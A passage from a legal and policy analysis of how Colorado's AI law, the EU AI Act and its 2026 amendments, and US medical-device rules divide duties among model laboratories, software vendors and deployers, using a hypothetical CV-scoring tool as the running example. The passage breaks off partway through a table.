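The employer that raises its threshold to 70 against the vendor's instructions is a hard case under this wording. The vendor would argue that nobody documented or intended use at 70. The employer would argue that it was screening applicants, as the vendor advertised, and that the vendor's software let it choose 70. Because the list is joined by "or", matching one item may be enough. The outcome therefore depends on how narrowly a court describes the use, though a vendor can avoid this uncertainty by locking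 the setting.

The act also voids any contract term that makes one company cover another company's liability for that other company's own discriminatory acts under Colorado law. Without this ban, the vendor in the 70–30 case could have used its sales contract to make the employer reimburse its $70,000 share, undoing the court's allocation. Small employers that cannot negotiate a vendor's standard terms gain most from the ban.

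Despite the ban, both companies can insure themselves, and a vendor can add the premium to its price. The ban also does not protect an employer that used the tool for an unintended purpose, provided the developer met its documentation duties.

### CVs in a general-purpose chatbot

Suppose an employer, instead of buying recruitment software, pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot, asks for a score from 0 to 100 and rejects everyone who scores below 70. The chatbot's terms forbid its use in hiring decisions. No court has yet interpreted the statute, so what follows is a reading of its text.

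The act excludes technology that converses with consumers to give information or answer questions if its terms prohibit use in consequential decisions, as they do here. The technology must also not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in such decisions. If "a person" means only the company that supplies the chatbot, the exclusion applies. The employer is then not a deployer and owes the applicant no notice, explanation or review under the act. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer, but the applicant may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

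"A person" probably includes the employer, which plainly intended to use the chatbot in a hiring decision, so the chatbot is probably covered. In section 1707, the drafters wrote "by the developer" when they meant the developer. The act also provides for deployers that use a tool off-label, and reading "a person" to mean only the developer would exempt the most obvious of them.

| Obligation | Employer | Laboratory |
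|---|---|---|
| Notice, explanation, correction and human review | Owes all of them | Owes none |
| Documentation | Receives none | Owes none, because it did not market or license the chatbot for these decisions |
| $100,000 in damages for discrimination | Owes the whole sum | Owes nothing under section 1707 |
| A term making the employer cover the laboratory's legal losses | Bound by it | Can enforce it |

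A laboratory whose terms ban using its chatbot for recruitment would owe recruiters no documents, even if it knew that thousands of them were ignoring the ban. Its documentation duty can begin when it becomes aware that people are using its product for consequential decisions, but only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. If its advertising recommended the chatbot for recruitment, however, the ban would not exempt it, because marketing a product for a use is enough to bring that use within the act.

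The August draft rules would have made the employer's position worse by requiring it to explain accurately why the chatbot gave an applicant a score of 64, even though no supplier is obliged to help.

### The exemptions

Several sectors have easier terms than other deployers. The table sets each one against what is known of its part in negotiating them.

| Who benefits | What they gain | What still applies | Evidence of a part in the talks |
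|---|---|---|---|
| Health care providers, health plans and their contractors under the federal health privacy law (HIPAA) | Exemption from the documentation, notice, review and enforcement sections | The rules for hiring decisions; a general notice to patients; disclosures when a tool decides on financial help; section 1707 | Health care companies hired lobbyists in 2025. A link to the 2026 terms is inferred |
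| Medical devices under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversight | The same exemption | Section 1707 | None documented |
| Insurers under Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms | Deemed compliance in their insurance business | The rules for their own hiring | None documented |
| Schools under the federal student records law (FERPA) | Can use their existing notice, correction and appeal procedures | The rights themselves | School groups sought amendments and welcomed the delay in 2025. A link is inferred |
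| Creditors | Can use the refusal notice that federal law already requires, if it also meets the state's requirements | Correction and human review | The Colorado Bankers Association lobbied in 2025. A link is inferred |

No link in the table is documented for the 2026 talks. KUNC describes the working group by broad sector and names the Colorado Technology Association as central to the negotiations, but it doesn't mention a hospital, bank, insurer or school group. Some exemptions are older than the working group. The 2024 act already treated insurers subject to the algorithm law as compliant and had a narrower exemption for health care, so the new text partly continues an earlier bargain.

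The strongest match between a request and the law concerns fraud. In 2025 the bankers' association and TechNet asked for fraud prevention to be excluded from the definition of a consequential decision, and SB 26-189 excludes it. Both are on record, and it is easy to infer, though not established, that the request led to the exclusion.

The health exemption also covers hospitals' contractors for services to the hospital, which hospitals may not welcome. A software vendor handling patients' data for a hospital does not have to supply the documents it would owe an employer, so a Colorado hospital has a better claim to an explanation of its recruitment software than of a program that predicts which patients will miss appointments.

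Colorado's bill had exemptions comparable to those that did not save AB 1018 in California, but it also settled the vendors' main complaint, and it passed easily. This suggests the vendors' liability was the larger obstacle, although Colorado's businesses were also under pressure to reach a deal because the 2024 act might otherwise take effect.

Some exempt sectors still object to the act. In July 2026 the American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) told the attorney general that it was much broader than comparable laws and duplicated federal rules for lenders. The concession means creditors don't have to send a second letter, but they must still add the state's information to the first.

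### Enforcement with 0.4 of an employee

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to document, notify, explain and review. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, the company must receive notice and 60 days to do so before the state acts. This requirement does not cover knowing or repeated violations, and it expires at the start of 2030.

The cure period suits faults such as a missing notice, which an employer can add in an afternoon. It does little for people the employer has already rejected without giving them one. An employer can also wait for a letter before complying, at little risk if the attorney general sends few.

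The attorney general may well send few notices. For the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, legislators gave his department $46,190, assuming the act would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The duties apply for only half of that year, and the department can use its existing consumer protection staff. Even so, that part-time post has to cover every employer, landlord, lender and school in the state that uses a covered tool. A low cost makes a bill easier to pass when a state is short of money, but this budget leaves little for supervision.

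From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions and cure periods involved developers and how many involved deployers. Those figures will be the first direct evidence of which side the state pursues.

### The attorney general's rules

The act leaves much of the detail to Attorney General Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules on explanations and consumers' rights by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists informal comments until 13 July, a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) notes that the Colorado Department of Law wanted advice on how to allocate responsibilities when deployers rely on tools that vendors operate. The department's answer, in its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*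 (2026), is meant to make information flow between the companies so that each understands its duties.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. Jordan Crenshaw responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw objected most strongly to the department's plan to presume that a tool's output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since the presumption would apply to a recruiter who independently agrees with an accurate tool.

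The logic is sound, but enforcement would be harder without a presumption, because the attorney general would have to prove what was in a recruiter's mind. The draft also lets an employer rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information, which a recruiter who had read the CVs could record.

Crenshaw also asked the department to confirm that the act does not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as threshold checks. That is reasonable for a rule that a nurse must hold a licence. But extending it to a cut-off of 70 on a model's score would exempt the hiring tool, because people set the cut-off, even though the model produces the score.

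The objection is stronger on data sources. The October draft would require deployers to name each source, including particular data brokers, and would presume that they know where their vendors got the data. The statute lists "sources" separately from "categories", which supports asking for names. But the presumption is hard to reconcile with the clause that limits the deployer's duty to what the developer has supplied, which allows for the possibility that the deployer was never told where the data came from.

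Crenshaw's argument about human review is weaker. The letter describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the definition also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

Consumer groups, by contrast, urged the department in July to close loopholes in the statute itself, in a joint effort by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. At the October hearing EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries told the same hearing that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Deployers that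 in 2025 had wanted developers to share more of the burden now joined them in asking for more time.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December 2026. The statutory duties should still begin on 1 January, because the effective-date clause does not make them conditional on the rules, although Davis Polk describes the act's start as depending on their completion. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication. The department offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future enforcement.

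## Duties along the supply chain: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives developers and deployers separate duties, as Colorado's laws do. It also puts duties on the laboratories that make general-purpose models, which Colorado's laws mostly do not. Companies and governments fought over those duties from 2021 to 2023, and the resulting law covers every company in the hiring example. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the provisions that concern the vendor and the employer until December 2027.

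The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment (such as filtering job applications), credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it plays only a minor part in a decision, but this exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring CVs is a form of profiling.

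### What the vendor owes

The Act calls the vendor a "provider", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). An employer that commissions its own scoring tool is therefore a provider too.

Articles 8 to 15 set the standards a high-risk system must meet, and Articles 16 to 22 set out what its provider must do to meet them and prove it.

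| Articles | Duty | What it means for the scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Find and reduce the risk of discrimination, including when customers misuse the tool in foreseeable ways |
| 10 | Data governance | Check the training and test data for bias |
| 11, 18 | Technical documentation | Write it before the first sale and keep it for ten years |
| 12, 19 | Logs | Build the tool to record its operation, and keep the logs the vendor controls |
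| 13 | Instructions for use | Tell the employer the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks |
| 14 | Human oversight | Make it possible for a recruiter to disregard or override a score |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach a suitable level of each and declare the accuracy |
| 17 | Quality management | Run written procedures for design, testing and monitoring |
| 20, 21 | Correction and cooperation | Fix, withdraw or recall a faulty tool, and answer the authorities |

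Article 22 also makes a vendor based outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, Article 16 requires the vendor to put the tool through a conformity assessment before sale, declare that it complies, attach the CE mark and enter the tool in an EU register.

The vendor carries out that assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. A vendor that rushes its checks can therefore still put a CE mark on its tool, and nobody may notice the poor checks until an employer complains or a regulator asks for the file.

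As written, Article 9 requires much more of the vendor than Colorado's 2026 law does. Colorado requires a vendor to disclose only the weaknesses it knows about, while Article 9 requires it to look for them and to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. An employer might predictably raise the threshold from 50 to 70 to get a shorter list, so a vendor that tested its tool only at 50 would struggle to defend its risk assessment.

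### What the employer owes

The Commission publishes the Act online article by article, and the European Commission's *Article 26* lists what deployers of high-risk systems must do. From December 2027 an employer that uses the scoring tool will have to:

- follow the vendor's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support for it;
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data;
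- monitor the tool and report risks and serious incidents;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
- tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, and tell its existing workers and their representatives before using such a system on them.

The vendor writes the instructions, so it partly decides the employer's duties. Article 26 ties monitoring to those instructions, so an employer must compare men's and women's pass rates every quarter if the instructions say to, but is not clearly required to if they don't mention pass rates. A vendor could also fill the instructions with demands that few customers will meet, such as reading every rejected CV, and point to them after a complaint. Regulators can object to such instructions when they examine the vendor, but an employer would have trouble objecting when buying the system.

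Suppose the employer compares pass rates at its threshold of 70 and finds that 20% of men and 13.6% of women get through. If the instructions permit that threshold and the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's rights, it must tell the vendor and the national authority and stop using the tool. If it concludes that the tool has broken discrimination law, it must report a "serious incident" at once. The Act's definition of that term includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a pattern of rejections can qualify. But EU law has no four-fifths rule for judging when a gap is large enough, and an employer that never compares the rates will never have reason to suspect anything.

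Comparing ethnic groups was harder until recently, because EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and some other characteristics. The 2026 amendments added Article 4a, which lets deployers process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. The article doesn't require anyone to do this, and it forbids passing the data to other parties, so a small employer could not send its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor for pooled testing. The vendor would have to work from totals that identify nobody.

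Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health cover. Recital 96 gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it affects, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it and what will happen if that harm occurs. The deployer can reuse an assessment the vendor has already written, and sends the result to the authority.

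Article 27 requires an assessment from a municipality that screens CVs with an AI tool, but not from a private retailer using the same tool. Read literally, it also covers a private hospital's hiring software, because the duty depends on who the deployer is, not on whether the decision concerns patients. Colorado's 2024 act would have required an annual assessment from nearly every deployer with 50 or more employees. The European duty is much narrower, which must have left fewer companies with a reason to fight it.

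Article 86 gives rejected applicants the right to have the employer explain the tool's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendments left the article's starting date at August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring tools as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then the right probably has no effect in hiring, and applicants have to rely on data protection and discrimination law.

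### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on all the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, a staffing agency that sells the vendor's tool under its own brand becomes the provider, though it can arrange by contract for the vendor to do the work this requires.

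Modification is harder to judge. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An employer that retrains the tool on its own past hires will probably meet that test if the vendor never expected customers to retrain it. If the vendor sells retraining as a feature and has assessed it, the vendor remains the provider. Likewise, a vendor that ships a threshold slider from 0 to 100 has planned for a setting of 70. If the instructions permit only 50, an employer that chooses 70 breaches its duty to follow them. The vendor could argue that the employer has also altered the intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the "conditions of use" in the instructions. No court has decided the point, and treating a moved threshold as a new product would be a harsh interpretation.

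Once a deployer becomes the provider, the original company stops being the provider of that system. It still has to give the new provider the information and access it needs. The 2026 amendments specified these as technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

A company can avoid this duty to cooperate with customers by clearly specifying that they must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception is of little use to the recruitment vendor, whose tool was high-risk from the start, but it suits the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

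An employer might paste CVs into a chatbot whose terms prohibit its use for hiring decisions. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) says that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably count as changing its purpose, which would make the deployer the provider. The employer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, a conformity assessment and a CE mark for a product it did not build, and the chatbot's maker would not have to help. In Colorado, the same employer would owe applicants a notice, an explanation and a review.

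Almost no employer in that position could meet the provider's duties, so the effect is close to a ban on screening CVs with a general chatbot. This protects applicants if recruiters know about it, but a recruiter who uses a chatbot to save time will probably not have read Article 25, and that article does not require the chatbot's maker to find out.

### What the laboratory owes the vendor

The laboratory's duties come from a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which has applied since August 2025. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the maker of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, publish a summary of the model's training content, have a copyright policy, and give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation for those companies must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well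 enough for them to meet their own duties.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a laboratory must tell the vendor: the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the technical means of integrating the model, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. This improves on voluntary disclosure, since laboratories scored 15% on average for openness about their training data in the transparency index described earlier. But the list does not include test results, which the laboratory has to record and give to the authorities on request. To get them, a vendor would have to argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without seeing how the model performed on, say, paired CVs.

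Laboratories can also withhold trade secrets. The documentation duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they are among the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

Article 25 gives vendors of high-risk systems a second way to get information. They must make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component in the system, specifying the information, access and help the supplier will give. Open-source tools are exempt, but open-source general-purpose models are not. A laboratory that posts a modest open model online therefore owes the vendor no documentation under Article 53, but the two must still make an agreement under Article 25, even though a vendor that downloaded the weights may have nobody to make it with.

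Schnurr found other places where real supply chains do not fit the article. Many vendors get a model through a cloud service, so they have a contract with the cloud company but not with the laboratory. An AI agent that checks a candidate's employment history may call a search engine while it runs, and the search company won't know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr doubts that the vendor could get a written agreement from the search company, and considers it unclear whether that company has any duty. Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find the obligations uncertain or excessive may refuse to supply high-risk products. Microsoft and Apple, which both supply such inputs, are among the members that supported the research series, though the think tank that published the paper says its authors work independently.

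The warning that Article 25 could lead laboratories to withhold models from Europe is plausible. From 2024 Meta withheld its licence for some image-reading Llama models from companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. But data protection law was probably its larger concern, so the case does not show that Article 25 would have the same effect.

#### The compute threshold for modifiers

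Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the chain into model makers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act has no separate category for fine-tuners, the companies that train an existing model further, so the European Commission had to decide when a fine-tuner becomes the maker of a new model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification should make it one.

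Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If it cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. It then has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

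The recruitment vendor is far below this threshold. Suppose it trains the model on a million old applications of 1,000 tokens each, a billion tokens in all, and the laboratory originally used 13 trillion, the leaked figure for GPT-4. If computing power rises in proportion to the text, the vendor has used less than 0.01% of the laboratory's computing power. It would need more than 4,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

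For the hiring tool this hardly matters, because the vendor already answers for the whole system as its provider. It matters more when a firm modifies a model to build something that is not high-risk. The California committee's figures on SB 1047 showed that very little further training can change a model considerably, so a small firm can do that without taking on any of the model maker's duties. The European threshold spares thousands of small firms from regulation as model makers, which is a reasonable aim, but the computing power used is a poor measure of how much a model has changed.

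### The fight over general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. It tied duties to a system's intended purpose, and these models had no specific purpose. A vendor that built a hiring tool on such a model would have been responsible for the entire product, including faults in the model, which it could not inspect.

In late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out how. In March 2023 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. In June Parliament adopted a milder position, which created a category of "foundation models" whose makers would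 have to identify foreseeable risks. It did not class the models themselves as high-risk.

Large developers wanted the law to focus on how AI is used. According to minutes of a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". Google wrote in September that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only when someone deploys them for high-risk purposes. In a letter the same year, about fifteen trade associations asked that developers be allowed to limit their liability for what third parties do with their models. The California Chamber and its allies made much the same request about SB 53 two years later.

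Much of this history comes from *Byte by byte*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published before the negotiations ended. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and obtained many of the documents through freedom of information requests. It mainly accuses the largest technology companies of trying, with considerable success, to shift the burden of compliance from those who create AI to those who deploy it.

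The documents it quotes only partly support the first half of the charge. Microsoft's March position would have left most of the duties with whoever built or used an application. In its later paper, Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach and asked for "feasible requirements for foundation model providers", accepting that model makers would have some duties. The changes it wanted, such as removing the references to independent experts and exempting models that are not on the market, would have reduced outside scrutiny of developers without giving deployers any new duty, though deployers have more to find out for themselves when nobody has checked the model.

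The evidence of influence is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament registered in 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. The true total was probably higher, since many members did not yet have to register their meetings. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These counts measure access rather than influence. The dates are consistent with Parliament having dropped the high-risk label because of the lobbying, or because members such as the conservative Axel Voss thought it would cover many harmless activities.

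The group also accuses Microsoft of inside knowledge. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, the company argued for rules on only the most capable category of models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering such a tier. Microsoft may have had a tip, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, because the idea was already in circulation. Google had used almost the same words in early September.

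Corporate Europe Observatory complained in an earlier report, *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, that both Parliament and the Council had postponed the question of general-purpose AI. That was accurate at the time, but both bodies went on to regulate the models, and then so did the final Act. The title of the last part of *Byte by byte*, "An act with no teeth left", was too pessimistic.

Some European governments opposed the rules as strongly as the American companies did. French officials thought Parliament's rules too strict, and France and Germany each had a promising AI laboratory, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. At a negotiating session in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. A joint paper that the three governments circulated that month took a slightly softer position, proposing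 that model makers publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

Large industrial companies, which would mostly be deployers, also sided with the developers. The chairman of Airbus helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that objected to heavy regulation of foundation models and to the costs and liability risks for companies "developing and implementing" them. The letter presented developers' and deployers' costs as one problem and called for less regulation of both.

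The deal reached in December 2023 gave every side something. All makers of general-purpose models must provide documentation, and makers of the most powerful models have further duties. Makers of open models are exempt from much of the paperwork, which helped Mistral. The deal also kept codes of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with legal duties the Commission can enforce. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed the first code in 2025, but Meta refused.

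### Two associations, both speaking for small firms

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which claims to represent 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, objected to the plan for self-regulation. It argued that if the makers of large models had no binding duties, the burden of compliance would move to the smaller companies that build on those models.

One would expect small firms to take this position if they wanted developers to share their costs, but American start-ups and their investors took the opposite one over SB 1047. The difference probably lies in what else each law contained. SB 1047 put almost no duties on firms downstream, so duties on laboratories could only harm them. The European draft already bound any small firm that sold a hiring tool or a credit score. Those firms would need documentation in any case, so requiring laboratories to supply it reduced their costs.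 The Alliance's members are also mostly vendors and integrators, and an association of hairdressers or estate agents might have cared much less.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies as well as national industry federations, claimed to speak for small firms too, and has said it represents 45,000 businesses. In November 2023 it backed the three governments and argued that Europe should not regulate promising young model makers out of existence. Neither association's total shows how many small firms held its view, since both reach most small firms through national federations.

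DIGITALEUROPE's best-known argument was that a company of 50 people might have to spend more than €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market, a figure it attributed to Commission data. It probably comes from the study behind the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year.

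The €300,000 estimate is reasonable for a start-up that sells high-risk software and has no quality management system. Most AI products are not high-risk and don't need such a system, and a company that already has one, as many manufacturers do, would pay far less to extend it. Most of the estimate is also a set-up cost, so a second product would not cost another €300,000.

More importantly, the figure measures the cost of the duties on vendors of high-risk systems, but DIGITALEUROPE used it in a statement that also opposed rules for models. Dropping the model rules would not have saved the 50-person vendor any of the €300,000. It might have raised the vendor's costs, because the vendor would have had to test the model without the laboratory's documentation. The figure therefore supports the DIGITAL SME Alliance's position better than DIGITALEUROPE's.

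Fixed compliance costs also bear on the choice between placing duties on vendors and placing them on deployers. A vendor with 300 customers can recover €300,000 by charging each of them €1,000, whereas 300 employers that each had to test the tool would repeat much of the same work. With three customers, the vendor would have to charge each €100,000 and would probably not launch the product. Fixed duties on vendors therefore cost society little when the vendor is large, but they also favour large vendors, which can spread the cost over more customers.

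In 2026, legislators amended the EU AI Act to let small and medium-sized firms set up a simplified quality management system, provided they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only very small firms had this option.

### The 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them.

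| Provisions | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | February 2025 | Already in force, but weaker since 27 July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency about chatbots and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
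| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay covers both vendors and deployers, and includes the impact assessment in Article 27 and the rules in Article 25 on who becomes a provider. *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* (Angene, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 31 July that it would start enforcing the transparency rules on schedule. Those rules would require a vendor to disclose that a candidate is talking to a chatbot, but not an employer to disclose that software scored a CV.

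Laboratories therefore already have duties to vendors, but vendors' duties to employers are not yet in force. Developers of large models spent years arguing that the law should focus on how AI is used, yet for at least sixteen months after August 2026 it regulates their models more than most uses. The laboratories' duties are much lighter than the vendors' will be, though, and a vendor with no deadline of its own has less reason to insist on the documents that laboratories must provide.

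#### Who wanted the delay

The official reasons for delaying the rules are practical. The technical standards that would tell vendors how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise vendors. The European Commission said consultations in 2025 had revealed these problems. Applying the rules without standards would have been expensive for a small vendor, which would have had to guess what "suitable" accuracy means and might have guessed wrong.

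The best-known request came in July 2025, when the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, then in November proposed delaying only the high-risk rules, which gave the companies most of what they had asked for on those systems. As in Colorado, developers and deployers found it easier to agree on a delay than on who should do the compliance work.

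More than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms that November, saying it would weaken people's rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern that postponing the high-risk rules would leave people without protection for longer against systems already in use. The standards argument does not resolve this concern, because many of the deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the tool or appointing a trained recruiter to oversee it, do not depend on technical standards. Legislators could have kept the original date for those duties and postponed the rest.

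In the final negotiations, the main obstacle was the list of regulated products rather than the delay. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the list held up a deal expected in late April 2026. Machinery manufacturers gained the most, because the amendments moved machinery to its own sector's rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June.

#### Softer duties on staff training

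The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. This was one of the few duties that covered every deployer, whatever it used AI for. The Commission proposed to remove this duty and have governments encourage training instead. The final text keeps a duty on companies, but requires them only to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without having to guarantee any particular level.

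The stated reason for the change was the burden on smaller firms. An employer could now probably comply by circulating a short guide to its recruiters. The change matters little for hiring tools in the long run, because Article 26 will require the people overseeing them to be competent and trained from December 2027. It matters more for office workers who use a general chatbot, since Article 26 does not cover them and they may be the ones pasting in CVs.

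#### Stronger duties on suppliers

Legislators postponed the duties on vendors and deployers, but at the same time they strengthened suppliers' duty to help vendors. Article 25 now lists AI models among the things that need a written agreement. A company that breaks its duty to cooperate can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The change addresses the complaint that small firms made in 2023, but it will apply only when the rest of the high-risk rules do.

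The fine covers "providers and operators", and the Act defines an operator as a provider, manufacturer, deployer, representative, importer or distributor. A laboratory is a provider. A company that sells only training data, or one that runs a search engine an AI agent uses, may be none of these, so it might not face the fine even if it has a duty to cooperate.

The new ban on AI-generated intimate images divides responsibility differently. A company may not sell an image generator that predictably and repeatedly produces such images of real people without their consent unless the generator has reasonable safeguards, and the company must consider how users might get round them. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system to make such images. Legislators here put the heavier duty on the maker of a tool with many lawful uses, which they had declined to do for chatbots and hiring. This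 was sensible, because the people who create these images have no reason to follow instructions. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes private individuals acting for personal reasons, so only the maker's duty and the criminal law cover most of the abuse.

#### Tools already on the market

The delay also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules will not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption extends to further copies of the same product. A vendor that launches its scoring tool in November 2027 could still sell it unchanged in 2029, and an employer that bought it then would have none of the duties in Article 26. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

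Hiring software changes often, so most vendors will probably lose the exemption within a few years. The Act does not define a significant change, but a vendor that replaces the underlying model would struggle to deny having made one. A vendor that knows this has a reason to keep an old model after a better one is available, even if the old model favours men, because replacing it would bring the tool under the Act. Discrimination and data protection law would still apply to the employer, and any claim for damages would depend on those laws and on national liability rules, including those implementing the EU's new Product Liability Directive.

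## Duties on the manufacturer first: medical devices

Medical-device law in the United States has put most duties on the developer since 1976. A company that sells a device, which can be software, must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective for a stated medical use. The hospital that buys it must report deaths and serious injuries but has few other federal duties, so hospitals and doctors have had little reason to fight the law.

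This arrangement suits AI less well, because software can be accurate at the hospitals where its maker tested it and inaccurate at others. In 2024 federal regulators told hospitals to look for discrimination in their decision tools, and from 2025 they required vendors of records software to disclose how their predictive tools work. The duty on hospitals is still in force, but the one on vendors ends on 28 December 2026.

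### What the FDA requires of the maker

The FDA judges a device against its intended use, which the maker sets through its labelling and marketing. Most makers of AI devices file a 510(k) notification to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a "De Novo" review, and the riskiest need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

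After the device goes on sale, the maker must run a quality system, keep the labelling accurate, and report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days. It also needs a new review before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That rule suits an infusion pump better than software that its maker retrains every few months, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a maker's plan for future changes. A maker that stays within its plan can update the software without a new submission.

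A hospital must tell the FDA and the maker within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death. It must also tell the maker about a serious injury, but it doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. Doctors' own practices don't have to report any of these events.

The FDA does not regulate medical practice either. Congress has barred it from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition, so off-label use is lawful. The FDA can, however, act against a manufacturer that promotes off-label use. A doctor who uses a device off-label answers mainly to malpractice law and a state licensing board.

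### One device from clearance to the bedside

Suppose a company makes software that reads head CT scans and moves any scan with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's queue. The company tests it on 400 stored scans from three hospitals, 200 with a bleed and 200 without. The software flags 180 of the scans with a bleed (a sensitivity of 90%) and does not flag 180 of those without (a specificity of 90%). The FDA clears it, and a hospital that took no part in the tests buys it.

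| Stage | Federal duty | Who must check accuracy at this hospital |
|---|---|---|
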